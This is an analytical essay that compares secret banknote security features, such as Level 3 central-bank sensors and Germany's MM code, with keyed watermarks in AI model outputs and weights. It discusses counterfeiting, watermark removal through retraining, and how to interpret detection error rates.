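# Secret banknote features as a model for watermarks in AI model weights

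## Background on banknote features and model watermarks

A banknote security feature, such as a watermark in the paper or an ink that changes colour, helps people tell genuine notes from counterfeits. Central banks publicise most of these features but keep a few secret so that only their own machines or inspectors can check them. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can similarly watermark a model with a hidden pattern or behaviour that shows up only when someone tests for it with a secret key. Lawmakers could require these watermarks, but many people who run the models would then want to remove them. Can a mark that only its issuer can check survive when the owner of the marked object wants to defeat it?

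The issuer is the central bank or model developer that makes the marked object and holds the secret for checking it. The holder is anyone who possesses the object and whom the issuer does not trust, such as a person with a banknote or a user with a copy of the model. An issuer-held feature is a mark that only the issuer, or inspectors it authorises, can check.

### Who can check a banknote

The industry grades banknote features by who can check them. Reconnaissance's *Level 1, 2, 3 and 4 security features*, a short definition from a publisher that covers the currency trade, credits the scale to the European Central Bank (ECB).

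Level 1 features are for the public, who check them without tools. One example on current euro notes is the large number in the bottom left corner, whose ink changes from emerald green to deep blue with the viewing angle, according to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Level 2 features are for people who handle cash for a living and have a lamp, a magnifying glass or a machine. Under ultraviolet light, the stars of the European flag on the same notes glow yellow. Level 3 features are for central banks alone. In a summary of his December 2013 talk, Yves Timmermans of the National Bank of Belgium writes that central banks' sorting machines read several features, some of them "exclusively reserved for them and known to them alone". A commercial example is the M-Feature from the German banknote maker Giesecke+Devrient, whose *Level 2 Security Features* places it at this level.

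A banknote's secret layer can contain several features. *Banknote design for retailers and public* (De Heij, 2010), a study for the Dutch central bank, reproduces the ECB's plan for the second series of euro notes: six features for the public, two for shop staff, at least four for automatic devices and four to six for central banks' sorting machines. The Dutch bank used a probability calculation to justify giving each group several features. If a counterfeiter has one chance in 1,000 of reproducing a feature well, and the features are statistically independent, the chance of reproducing three is one in a billion. The independence assumption is weak, because a counterfeiter with good equipment or inside knowledge is likely to reproduce all three well.

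A feature can also move down the scale. Ultraviolet features entered use in the 1970s as machine-readable features for central banks, and de Heij reports that they had become features for shops by about 1985. The industry does not quite agree on terms at the top of the scale. Reconnaissance adds a Level 4 for forensic examination by central banks and police, whereas *GUARDIAN™ Security Features*, from CCL Secure, another banknote maker, includes forensic analysis in Level 3. The distinction that matters for a comparison with AI is between Level 2, where the issuer gives outsiders the means of checking, and Level 3, where it does not.

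### Weights and the software around them

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it does. Given a text, a computer uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A separate and much smaller program, the sampling code, then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the calculation again.

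Many developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. With an open-weight model, anyone may download, run and change the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

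The best open-weight models are also close to the best closed ones in capability. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they had trailed by an average of four months since January. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October. Someone who dislikes a closed model's watermark can therefore switch to an unwatermarked open model with only a modest loss in quality.

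### Marks in the sampling code and marks in the weights

Most watermarks for AI text are generation-time watermarks, which the sampling code adds as it picks each token. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) describe the structure these watermarks share in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*. Each has a secret key ξ, a function f that uses the key to shift the model's probabilities before each pick, and a detector that takes a text and the key and returns yes or no. If the weights give the distribution p(· | x) for the token after text x, the sampling code draws from f(p(· | x), x, ξ) instead. The key drives a pseudo-random function, so the shifts look random to anyone without the key.

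In one well-known design, the key and the preceding token together select a quarter of the vocabulary as "green" tokens at each step, and the sampling code makes those tokens somewhat more likely. The detector repeats the selection and counts the green tokens in the text. A reader without the key can't tell which tokens are green. In 200 tokens of ordinary writing, about 50 will be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6, and only about one such text in a hundred will reach 65. A marked text of the same length might contain 100.

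Someone who has the weights can generate unmarked text. The weights yield p(· | x), the distribution before any shift, and the holder can sample from it directly with any of the free programs that run language models. The function f never runs, so the text carries no mark. The holder needs neither the key nor any skill in attacking watermarks. Casper and colleagues note more generally that a user who has the weights can trivially disable safety tools outside the model, such as filters for harmful requests.

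A lasting mark therefore has to be embedded in the weights, and is called a weight-embedded watermark. In the notation of Gloaguen and colleagues, the issuer applies a function g to the original weights θ and releases only the altered set, g(θ, ξ). Ordinary sampling then produces marked text because the altered weights already shift the distribution it draws from. An issuer can train the pattern into the weights or edit them directly, and the loss of text quality has been shrinking. *MarkTune* (2025) reports results close to those of generation-time (also called inference-time) watermarking. The holder of these weights can no longer avoid the mark by swapping the sampling code, but can still change the weights.

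### Marks on the output and marks on the model

The watermarks described so far mark a model's output and help to establish whether a text came from a particular issuer's model. A teacher, a newspaper or an online platform passes the text to the issuer or an authorised inspector, who runs the detector with the detection key, the secret information that the test requires. The inspector does not need to find the computer that produced the text or the person who ran it. Some methods also require the issuer's own copy of the weights, because the detector has to run the text through the model.

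An ownership watermark is a secret behaviour that shows that a suspect model derives from the issuer's model. *VertMark* (2026) describes one way to make such a watermark. Each token in a language model has an embedding, a row of numbers that represents its meaning. The issuer chooses secret pairs of words, a trigger and a replacement, and overwrites the trigger's embedding with a rescaled and slightly noisy copy of the replacement's. The marked model should then handle the trigger much as if it were the replacement. There is no reason to expect this behaviour from another developer's model, so the issuer can test a suspect model for it.

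An inspector can check for an output watermark using only the text, even if the model that wrote it runs on a private machine, although the mark is harder to detect in short or heavily edited text. Checking for an ownership watermark requires the suspect weights or at least the ability to send the model queries, and someone who runs the model privately provides neither. A legislature therefore needs output watermarks to trace synthetic text, but ownership watermarks are more useful if its concern is stolen or unlicensed models.

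### Copying, removal and detection errors

Copying and removal are different attacks on a mark and need different defences. Copying means putting a valid mark, or one that passes for valid, on something the issuer did not make, as counterfeiters do with banknotes. Removal means making a mark undetectable while keeping the marked object useful. Wrecking a model also gets rid of its watermark, but leaves the holder with nothing worth running. A holder may prefer a model without its watermark, while a banknote is worse without its secret feature.

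Detectors make mistakes even when nobody attacks them. A false positive occurs when the detector flags an unmarked object, and a true positive when it flags a marked one. The rates of both depend on the threshold. In the counting design above, a threshold of 65 green tokens wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked texts. A lower threshold would catch more marked texts but also wrongly flag more unmarked ones. Successful copying adds false positives, and successful removal lowers the true-positive rate.

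Suppose an inspector receives 10,000 unmarked texts and 100 marked ones, and the detector has a 90% true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 90 of the marked texts and 100 of the unmarked ones, so more than half of its 190 alarms are wrong. At a 5% false-positive rate, there would be 500 wrong alarms. The rarer marked texts are among the submissions, the stricter the threshold has to be.

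A detection rate means little without its false-positive rate. After Gloaguen and colleagues trained a small watermarked model further on unmarked web text, the detector recognised 73% of the model's texts at a 5% false-positive rate and 47% at a 1% rate.

### How weights change after release

Holders often change weights for reasons unrelated to watermarks. As evidence, Gloaguen and colleagues cite almost 200,000 models, with over 200 million downloads, on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. They use "durability" for how well a watermark survives changes to the weights, such as retraining, and "robustness" for how well it survives edits to the text, such as paraphrasing.

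Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data, for example to improve its mathematics or to turn it into a chat assistant. The new data normally carries no watermark, so the model's watermark can fade unintentionally as the weights adapt to the data. Merging combines the weights of two or more related models into one, often by a kind of averaging. Merging a watermarked model with its unmarked original dilutes the watermark.

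Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, commonly 8 or 4 bits each, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Engineers design it to disturb the model as little as possible, and Gloaguen and colleagues found that nearly all the watermarks they tested were robust to it.

*OpenStamp* (2026) tests innocent and hostile changes to the weights separately. It uses fine-tuning on general web text to simulate an adversary trying to erase the watermark, and quantization and fine-tuning on instructions to represent what ordinary users do after a release. The simulated attack weakened every watermark in the comparison. However, ordinary fine-tuning on a broad enough collection of text is much the same operation as that attack, and the detector's result does not depend on motive. An inspector who finds no watermark in a changed model therefore cannot infer from this alone that the holder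 meant to remove it.

In federated learning, a server repeatedly sends a model to many clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data, which stays with the client, and the server averages the versions they send back. The clients are holders in the full sense because they have the weights and can do what they like with them between rounds. But an issuer that runs the server handles the shared model again in every round, while the publisher of an open-weight model has no further access to the copies people have downloaded.

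## Keeping the check in the issuer's hands

### A covert material and its sensor

The M-Feature, Giesecke+Devrient's Level 3 product, consists of an invisible material and a sensor. The material goes into the paper, the printing or both. The sensor sits in the central bank's sorting machine and recognises the material as notes pass at high speed. According to Giesecke+Devrient's 2022 brochure *The M-Feature®*, more than 70 central banks rely on the feature, which protects over 100 billion notes in circulation.

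Central banks also buy the feature to save labour. Sorting machines reject any note they cannot classify, and staff then have to examine it by hand. Giesecke+Devrient says in *The M-Feature® for banknote security* that the feature cuts these rejects by up to 80%. The company says the sensor can also pick out composed notes, which are pieced together from parts of different notes, and that it stops counterfeits from being shredded unnoticed. A central bank gives depositors full value for worn notes, so it loses the face value of every counterfeit it shreds by mistake.

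The brochure claims that the feature "can't be counterfeited". Outsiders can't test this, because the company designed the system for central banks. The absence of known forgeries is only weak evidence for the claim. If a forgery passed the sensor's check and no other feature gave it away, the central bank would put it back into circulation as a genuine note, and nobody would count it as a forgery.

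The manufacturer of a Level 3 feature has to know it too, so it is slightly inaccurate to say that only central banks do. Because the manufacturer has more than 70 customers, a leak there could affect many currencies at once. Giesecke+Devrient offers solutions exclusive to one customer, which should limit the damage if one bank's version became known.

### From the shop to the laboratory

A shopper withdraws a €20 note from a cash machine and spends it at a bakery. The baker can feel the paper and tilt the note, and may own an ultraviolet lamp or a small detector. When the baker deposits the day's takings, the commercial bank's machine reads the Level 2 features, which include ultraviolet, infrared and magnetic signals. The bank can then pay the note out to another customer or send it to the national central bank, where the sorting machine also reads the Level 3 features. Laboratories examine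 notes that remain in doubt, and Giesecke+Devrient lists forensic and counterfeit laboratories among the places that use its feature. The national central banks do the physical work; the ECB has no cash office and handles no notes, according to its *Issuance and circulation*.

The ECB's *Decision of the European Central Bank of 16 September 2010* (ECB/2010/14) sets the rules for the commercial part of this route. They apply to "cash handlers", which include banks, cash-transport companies, and shops and casinos that pay out notes through cash dispensers. Before a cash handler passes a note on, it must have the note checked for authenticity and wear, either by a type of machine that a national central bank has tested or by staff who know the public security features. Notes that pass the machine check can go into cash machines, but notes checked only by staff can be paid out only over the counter,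 as the ECB's *Banknote recirculation by credit institutions and other cash handlers* explains.

None of these checks requires a Level 3 feature. The decision also exempts the central banks' own checks from its rules. The ECB can therefore publish detailed duties for everyone else without describing which features the central banks' machines detect.

A cash handler cannot decide for itself whether a suspect note is genuine. It must hand the note to the national authorities immediately, and within 20 working days at the latest. An amendment, *Decision (EU) 2025/2182 of the European Central Bank* (2025), makes clear that the handler must send any available information about the account holder with a suspected counterfeit, whether a machine or a trained employee flagged it. This gives investigators a lead to the person who deposited the note.

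The amendment also deals with false alarms. In some euro countries, a high percentage of the suspect notes turned out to be genuine, and customers had to wait for their money while the authorities examined the notes. A national central bank can now allow cash handlers to run suspect notes through a second tested machine. If both machines classify a note as suspect, it goes to the authorities. If the second machine classifies it as genuine, the cash handler still cannot pay it out and must promptly send it to the central bank.

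Because counterfeits are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. In its annual report for 2025, the ECB counts 14 detected counterfeits per million genuine notes in circulation. A machine that wrongly flagged one genuine note in 10,000 would flag 100 per million, about seven times the number of detected counterfeits. One remedy, as with rare marked texts, is for someone with a better test to check the flagged notes again.

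### Testing detectors without sharing the secret

Companies that make detectors for shops need realistic counterfeits to test them on, which central banks have. Under the procedure in the ECB's *Testing of banknote authentication devices*, a manufacturer submits its device to a national central bank, which tests it free of charge. The test deck contains genuine notes, counterfeits from circulation and documents that the central banks made to reproduce certain properties of euro notes.

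The device must detect every counterfeit in the deck and accept 90% of the genuine notes. The deck has 20 genuine notes for each denomination and series that the device supports. The ECB then lists the device on its website for 12 months. New counterfeits keep appearing and the central banks update the deck, so the device must pass another test to stay on the list.

A manufacturer can use this procedure to find out whether its device can catch current counterfeits. The manufacturer does not need to know anything about Level 3, because the central bank holds the deck and already knows which notes are genuine. A developer could test other companies' watermark detectors the same way, with a collection of marked and unmarked texts, while keeping a second mark secret.

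To pass, a device may reject up to one genuine note in ten but must catch every counterfeit in the test deck. That rate of false rejections is tolerable for cash because a shop can refuse the note or send it for a better examination. A watermark detector that wrongly flagged one student essay in ten would need an equally dependable second check.

Larger machines that sort notes for recirculation have their own tests under the 2010 decision. The Bundesbank also spot-checks machines in use to make sure they still work as they did in the manufacturer's test. But machine makers need more than a pass or fail result to design good Level 2 sensors. Timmermans writes that central banks now have to release many more technical specifications than they used to, which increases the risk of a leak. Central banks can avoid releasing specifications for Level 3 features only because nobody else has to read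 those features.

### How often the issuer sees a note

Commercial banks returned 24.5 billion notes to the euro area's central banks in 2025, according to the ECB. There were 31.3 billion notes in circulation at the end of the year, so each note was returned about 0.8 times per year, or once every 15 months on average. Some currencies come back less often, such as Albania's, whose notes were returned an average of 0.66 times in 2022, according to Currency News.

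Individual notes differ widely from the average. According to ECB data, 529 million €20 notes went back to the euro area's central banks in May 2026 alone. Other notes stay in a drawer for years. The Bundesbank (2026) estimates that, by value, only about 4% of the notes it has issued are used for everyday payments in Germany, while 50% are kept there as a store of value and 46% are abroad. Large notes count for more in these shares than they would in a count of notes, but the shares still show how much of the currency can remain where the issuer doesn't see it.

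The issuer also does not decide when it will see a note. When the ECB began raising interest rates in 2022, keeping cash at home became more expensive, and deposits of large notes at the Bundesbank rose. In 2025, returns across the euro area fell by 0.9 billion notes, partly because commercial banks paid out more of the notes they received instead of sending them back. A note that a commercial bank recirculates does not get a Level 3 check that time.

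Even so, the return flow lets a central bank check billions of notes for its secret features each year. It does not have to suspect anyone or search for the notes. People deposit them because they want the money in their accounts, and banks send the notes they don't need back to the central bank.

The output of an AI model has no comparable route back to the developer. A company that runs a model on its own servers generates every text but does not learn where users publish it. A developer that releases a model's weights sees neither the texts nor the computers that produce them. Nobody earns anything by returning a text to the developer, so the developer can run its detector only on texts that it finds itself or that someone else submits.

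With an issuer-held text watermark, a developer can therefore check text that has raised suspicion, whereas the issuer of a banknote can inspect notes routinely. To inspect more text, the developer has two main options. It can run a detection service and keep the key on its own servers, but then people who want a text checked must send it to the developer, even if it is confidential. Unrestricted access would also let someone edit a marked text and resubmit it until the detector no longer found the watermark. Timmermans similarly worries that a counterfeiter could open a bank account under a false identity and test forgeries anonymously in the bank's deposit machines. The other option is to give outsiders a closed detector that contains the key but does not reveal it.

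### A secret sensor in other people's machines

German banks used closed detectors of this kind for debit cards. From 1979 the cards carried an MM code (short for *moduliertes Merkmal*, or "modulated feature"), a hidden pattern of material inside the plastic. A subsidiary of Giesecke+Devrient's predecessor company developed the code. From 1982, German cash machines received an "MM box" containing the sensor. The machines' manufacturers could not open or service this box.

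The code defended against copied cards. Criminals could fit a concealed reader to a cash machine and copy the data on a card's magnetic stripe (skimming). But the stripe held only half of the MM code, and the other half was the pattern inside the plastic. The box read both halves and used a cryptographic key to test whether they belonged together. Without that key, someone with only the stripe data could not calculate the hidden half. Reading it from the original card required a different sensor, and putting it into a new card required unusual manufacturing equipment.

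In July 1996 the German computer magazine *c't* published the sensor's working principle, describing the pattern as a bar code of two materials with different electrical properties. The code continued to protect German cards after that. In *Debit Card Fraud*, a 2012 article on the criminal law of skimming, Seidl reports that criminals always took copies of German cards abroad, because the MM code made it impossible to withdraw money in Germany with a cheap blank card.

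Niklasch (2011), who headed the card company EURO Kartensysteme, puts the losses abroad from forged German debit cards at €1.4 million in 2001 and €55.6 million in 2010. In 2010, criminals tampered with 1,729 cash machines in Germany to collect card data. They had to use the stolen data at foreign machines, which had no MM box.

This record suggests that the MM code worked wherever a machine checked it. But the code was not severely tested, because criminals who can use a simple copy across the border have little reason to spend money on defeating a difficult sensor at home. The code might have done worse if every country had installed the boxes, because defeating it would have been worth much more and the secret would have been in many more machines.

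Other countries chose checks that were less tied to their own cash machines. Kreditwesen (2015) describes a random-number system in Austria, France and Spain that could also stop forged cards abroad under some conditions. German banks eventually moved to chip cards that follow EMV, an international standard whose specifications are public and whose security depends on secret keys. By the start of 2011 all of Germany's cash machines, more than 55,000, used EMV, and issuers increasingly left the MM code off new cards. Losses fell to €14.1 million in the first half of 2011, though Niklasch gives some of the credit to other measures, such as devices that disrupt skimming. Criminals also shifted to countries without chip checks, including the United States, Kenya and South Africa.

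A closed watermark detector would be harder to protect than an MM box because it would be a program, which its users could copy and take apart. A developer that distributed one widely should expect someone to extract the key inside it. Keeping the key on a server avoids that problem but brings back the burdens of a detection service.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the role of the key

Cryptographers have long distrusted systems that depend on a secret design. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of the system. The modern version of his principle is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Designs are hard to keep secret because many people have to build, repair and use them, and they are hard to change once they leak. A key can be short, few people need to know it, and its owner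 can replace it.

The kind of text watermark that Gloaguen and colleagues describe follows this principle in its basic design. Researchers publish the method and the developer keeps only the key ξ secret, so other researchers can look for weaknesses in the method before anyone relies on it.

In a banknote feature, the line between design and key is less clear. The public can know that a note contains a covert material that a sensor reads, as Giesecke+Devrient's own advertising explains. The specific facts a forger would need serve as the key: which material it is, where it lies in the note, which of its properties the sensor measures and how much variation the sensor accepts. Without them, a forger cannot tell whether an imitation is good.

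By cryptographic standards, the material is a poor key, because every note with the feature contains it and anyone can study samples in a laboratory for years. Changing it is also much harder than choosing a new number, although Giesecke+Devrient says that central banks can add functions to a series already in circulation. But a forger who learns exactly what the material is still has to make or steal it and then apply it correctly, whereas someone who learns ξ can run the developer's detector, and mark any text as the developer's, with almost no effort.

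The main reason to keep Level 3 features secret is that they can still expose forgeries when the other levels fail. Counterfeiters can buy machines that read Level 2 features and improve their forgeries until these pass, but they can't practise this way on a central bank's sorting machine. Timmermans considers checks based on Level 2 features "naturally less robust" for this reason. He treats a rise in the share of counterfeits found by central banks, rather than private operators, as an early sign that forgeries are getting past private machines. Secret features therefore help the issuer monitor all the checks done by others, even if the features themselves catch few counterfeits.

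Central banks probably catch few counterfeits themselves. According to *Making cash fit for the future* (Esselink, 2026), banks, other financial institutions and cash-transport companies detected more than 85% of the counterfeits found in 2025. The ECB puts that year's total at about 444,000, which leaves fewer than 67,000 for everyone else, including shops, the police and central banks.

The case against relying on secrecy is that nobody can tell how strong a secret feature is. A central bank can commission attacks on its own feature, but it cannot draw on the thousands of independent researchers who examine a public cipher. It may also fail to notice a leak, since a former employee or supplier who sells the details has every reason to hide the sale. Secrecy also limits where a feature gives protection and to whom. The MM code gave no protection abroad, and a Level 3 feature gives none to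 a shopkeeper with a doubtful note.

Kerckhoffs's principle says that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes known, but it doesn't require the issuer to publish that design. Central banks come fairly close to following it when they back up several public features with several secret ones, as the ECB planned to do for the second series of euro notes. A developer should assume that people who want to defeat a watermark have read the papers about it. Without the secret key, they can't read the mark or apply it precisely to other text, but they may still be able to damage it by retraining the weights.

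### Issuers that do without Level 3

Some central banks may not need a secret layer, known as Level 3. In *Do You Need a Level 3 Security Feature?*, Strickland writes for the British banknote company De La Rue that Level 1 and 2 features are sometimes enough, and that issuers with a low risk of sophisticated counterfeiting may decide against Level 3. Most counterfeit euro notes have missing or badly imitated security features, so a careful shopper can recognise them by touching and tilting the note. An issuer that faces only forgeries like these would be paying for materials and sensors that rarely detected a counterfeit the public features hadn't already exposed.

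The benefit also depends on how often notes return to the central bank. If most notes stay abroad or in private savings, or if commercial banks do most of the sorting, the central bank would seldom use its sensors on them. It might do better to spend the money on features that shops and commercial banks can check.

A developer has less freedom than a central bank to drop the secret. A central bank without secret Level 3 features still has Level 1 features, which anybody can check and which remain hard to copy even though the bank explains them to the public. A keyed text watermark has no equivalent, because publishing the key so that everyone can check for the mark also lets everyone forge it.

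## Deciding whether the mark must resist copying or removal

A counterfeiter needs the mark to appear on the fake note, while someone who holds the weights of a watermarked model usually wants to remove it. Central banks have long experience with copying and much less with removal, so a designer who borrows their methods needs to know which attack each one was meant to stop.

### What counterfeiters copy and who notices

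Most counterfeiters imitate only the features the public knows, and many don't imitate even those. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) sorts counterfeiters into five classes, from people who alter single notes by hand to state-sponsored organisations. The "opportunists" were typically young adults who printed a few notes at a time on home office equipment and spent them in shops. The vast majority of these notes were detected at or near the till, and few reached a Federal Reserve Bank.

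That picture is nearly twenty years old, but most counterfeits of small denominations are still crude. Judson (2025), in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, reports that nearly 90% of counterfeits of $20 or less in the United States are low-quality notes made on inkjet printers and copiers. Someone with minimal training should recognise them with the naked eye.

Altered-design notes take even less effort. They have roughly the shape and colour of real money but carry words such as "movie money" or "prop copy". RAND's *Movie Money in the EU* (2024) reports that e-commerce sites sell them openly and that young people with no criminal record have started to use them. The wording gives sellers an excuse, and some judges have doubted that such an obvious fake meets the standard for a conviction. British law is stricter. The Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes*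 warns that a note printed with "Movie" or "Prop" may still be a counterfeit if it breaks the bank's conditions, which include being at least 25% smaller or larger than a real note.

Newer versions in Germany carry the word "facsimile" or "Geçersiz", Turkish for "invalid". The Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeits in circulation* points out that they imitate no security features, so anyone who checks them can immediately tell they are fake. They get into circulation because people accept them without checking.

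Other counterfeiters start from genuine money. The simplest method is to make a raised note, which the U.S. Secret Service's *Raised Notes* describes as a low-value note with higher numerals glued to its corners. A more convincing method is to bleach a low-value note and print a higher-value one on the paper. A Secret Service agent showed WFAE (2012), a North Carolina radio station, a $100 note of this type. It had a printed portrait of Benjamin Franklin but a watermark of Abraham Lincoln, because the paper came from a $5 note.

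Counterfeits made from bleached notes feel real and can pass tests of the paper. After a case in Hawaii involving a $100 note made from a real $1, a representative of the state's retailers told Moneywise that detection pens do not always work. Holding the note up to the light works, because a $1 note has no watermark. Counterfeiters in Colombia tried to get around that check too by gluing two bleached notes together and adding an imitation watermark and security thread, according to the American Numismatic Society's *How It Is Made, How It Moves*.

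Counterfeiters can't copy a feature they don't know about, unless they reuse genuine paper. If the paper contains a secret material that survives bleaching, they transfer it to the counterfeit unknowingly. A central bank can guard against this by varying the material between denominations, or by putting related materials in the paper and the ink so that the sensor can check whether they match.

Level 2 features do not reliably stop skilled counterfeiters. De Heij found that counterfeiters who target shops had made ultraviolet features that looked as good as those on genuine euro notes, or better. Other counterfeiters may not need this skill. In an opinion on a European Union programme against counterfeiting, the ECB (2025) repeats a warning that high-quality counterfeits and ready-made security features are increasingly available online.

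A forgery that gets past shops and commercial banks still has to pass the central bank's machines. *Catching Counterfeit Currency at the Atlanta Fed* (Pendered, 2025) explains that the Federal Reserve's machines check every note that more than 8,400 financial institutions deposit, and that some of the features they examine are not public.

In a simple model from the National Research Council, the central bank's late check matters most for counterfeits that fool nearly everyone else. Suppose people try to spend each circulating counterfeit θ times a year, a fraction s of those attempts succeed, and the Federal Reserve removes counterfeits at a rate β. Refusals at the till remove counterfeits at a rate θ(1 − s), so the total removal rate is θ(1 − s) + β. With θ = 50 and β = 10, if recipients refuse nine attempts in ten, the Federal Reserve removes 10 of every 55 counterfeits that have entered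 circulation, or 18%. If recipients accept nine in ten, it removes 10 of every 15, or 67%. The council chose these values of θ and β as an illustration and did not fit them to data.

### Supernotes and the dispute over their origin

Supernotes, the best-known near-perfect forgeries, are a family of counterfeit $100 bills that could fool some machines. In 1989 a teller at the central bank of the Philippines noticed something unusual about a $100 bill and set it aside, according to CoinWeek. The National Research Council says that an experienced cash handler caught the first supernote because it felt wrong.

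The makers of such notes use the same printing methods as the US government and may produce their own watermarked paper and special inks. The council adds that the makers may also build in hidden features to tell their forgeries from real money. Most cash handlers and some machines accept the notes, but the Federal Reserve and the Secret Service can still identify them.

In fiscal year 2005, the Secret Service recorded $1.4 million in supernotes passed inside the United States, only about 2.5% of all counterfeits passed there by value. Supernotes made up 82% of the much smaller sum of counterfeits it recorded abroad.

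The US government has accused North Korea of making supernotes. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *North Korean Counterfeiting of U.S. Currency* treats as confirmed that North Korea passed them in various countries. It reports that at least $45 million in notes thought to be North Korean had turned up, and cites estimates that the country earned $15 million to $25 million a year from counterfeiting.

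The evidence that North Korea also printed the notes is weaker. The US government kept its evidence secret, nobody had corroborated defectors' accounts of the printing, and North Korea denied everything. In favour of the accusation, manufacturers generally sell the necessary equipment only to governments, and a large printing operation would be hard to hide from the state in so closed a country.

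Swiss federal police questioned whether North Korea was capable of making the counterfeits. CBS News quotes their finding that the makers had issued 19 versions, which closely followed changes in the genuine notes. A ten-month investigation by the McClatchy newspapers, excerpted by the Numismatic Bibliomania Society, called the evidence against North Korea "uncertain at best". The public evidence that North Korea distributed the counterfeits is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made them.

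Whoever made them, supernotes are the best available evidence in favor of a secret layer. Their makers kept up with repeated public changes to the design, yet the authorities could still tell the notes from genuine ones. As with the M-Feature, though, a version that passed every official check would go undetected.

### What counterfeit counts miss

Counterfeits of the euro, the pound and the dollar are rare. *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (ECB, 2026) reports 14 counterfeits per million genuine notes, or one for every 71,000. The Bank of England reports about 200,000 counterfeits in 2025 and around 5 billion notes in circulation, or 40 per million. The 2025 count was about twice the 99,000 found in 2024, which was the lowest number in more than 30 years according to Bira (2026), a British retailers' association.

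Judson estimates that one in 80,000 dollar notes in the United States is counterfeit, and at most one in 40,000. This is close to the euro figure, but Judson estimates how many counterfeits are circulating at any one moment, while the ECB and the Bank of England count those found during a year. The Secret Service recorded $102 million in counterfeits passed in the United States in fiscal year 2023. If half of the $2.3 trillion in dollar notes is held there, that is about $89 of counterfeits found per million dollars of cash.

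To estimate the value of counterfeits in circulation from a year's finds, one has to know how long a counterfeit lasts. If the average is one month, $102 million a year implies about $8.5 million in circulation at a time, and if it is three months, about $25 million. Judson relies on investigators' experience that a counterfeit rarely survives more than a couple of transactions. In 2007 the National Research Council cited a much higher Secret Service estimate, that up to five times as much counterfeit money was circulating as the authorities recovered each year. Judson's figure is more recent and better explained, but the investigators' experience comes from notes that somebody caught, and better forgeries may last longer.

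Many counterfeits never enter the statistics. People who hand one in lose its face value and may have to answer questions, so they are tempted to destroy the note or keep it as a souvenir. Some shops tell their staff not to confront customers over suspect notes. Vending machines typically return the notes they reject. At least half of all dollar notes may be abroad, but nearly all the passed counterfeits in the Secret Service's data for 2023 come from inside the United States, because other countries' police handle their own cases.

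Counts of counterfeits in circulation also leave out those that police seize before they circulate. Agence Europe's *€1.2 billion in counterfeit money intercepted in operation coordinated by Europol* (2026) describes a campaign against postal shipments of counterfeit money between June and November 2025. The World Border Security Congress' *EUR 1.2 billion in counterfeit cash stopped in postal operation* reports that Romanian authorities alone intercepted over 4.8 million altered-design euro notes, more than ten times as many counterfeits as the ECB counted across all countries in 2025.

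Counts of counterfeits also miss perfect copies, and Judson assumes that the Federal Reserve detects every counterfeit it receives. A developer that counted detected watermarks would similarly miss every text from which someone had removed the mark, so a falling count could mean either less use of the model or more removal.

### Marks that the holder wants gone

Cash thieves face a problem closer to that of someone trying to remove a watermark. Many cash boxes contain a device that stains the notes with ink if someone forces the box open. Anyone later offered a stained note can see that it may be stolen. Thieves have tried to wash the ink out, but washing can also fade the printed colours and damage the security features.

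The ECB advises the public not to accept stained notes. They are still genuine, however, and under euro area rules the holder can ask a national central bank to exchange them. The holder must explain in writing how they were stained, and the central bank keeps the notes if it has good reason to suspect a crime. An innocent holder can therefore still recover the money.

A thief washing a mark off banknotes and someone removing a watermark from model weights both want to avoid ruining what they have, but the thief has the harder task. People know what a €50 note should look like, so a badly washed one stands out. Model weights have no standard appearance after release, because so many people retrain and merge them for ordinary reasons. If removing the watermark makes a model slightly worse, its user may notice, but someone who reads only one of its texts probably won't.

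Security ink also needs no secrecy. It protects cash because every shopkeeper can see it, which makes it more like a Level 1 feature than a Level 3 one. Central banks' success with stained notes is therefore weak evidence about whether a hidden mark can resist removal.

Some counterfeiters also try to remove marks. The Bundesbank's *Volume of counterfeits in Germany up again* reports that the "MovieMoney" label had been covered on some of the altered-design notes found in 2024. This hid the most obvious warning, but the notes still had none of the genuine security features. Deleting the words "written by AI" from the top of an essay is easier to get away with, because the essay does not have to pass any further test.

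Under an international agreement, commercial colour printers detect certain features of major currencies and will not print notes that have them. A counterfeiter therefore wants the printer to miss these features. The National Research Council judged that these blocks deter casual counterfeiters but are not foolproof against a determined hacker. A generation-time watermark on an open-weight model has the same weakness, because in both cases the protective software runs on a machine that the attacker controls.

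### What a missing mark means

The central bank puts the required features in every genuine note of a series, so a note that lacks one fails inspection, and a counterfeiter has to reproduce every feature the inspector checks. Text without a watermark passes because people's own writing has none, so someone who wants to hide a text's origin only has to weaken the mark until it falls below the detector's threshold.

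A missing watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote a text. Suppose an inspector receives 1,000 texts, of which people wrote 500, watermarked models wrote 300 and unmarked models wrote 200. The detector finds 90% of the marked texts, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore. It flags 270 texts and leaves 730 unflagged, of which AI wrote 230 (32%). A negative result therefore lowers the probability of AI authorship from 50% to 32%.

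Now suppose holders remove the watermark from half of the marked models' texts. The detector flags only 135, and AI wrote 365 (42%) of the remaining 865. A negative result becomes weaker evidence against AI authorship, and the inspector cannot tell from an individual text whether someone removed a mark from it. If people with something to hide are the most likely to remove the mark, the detector mostly flags texts from people who didn't mind being identified.

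A missing ownership watermark is just as ambiguous. The suspect model may be a stolen copy that someone has altered, or another developer may have trained it independently. The issuer needs other evidence to tell which.

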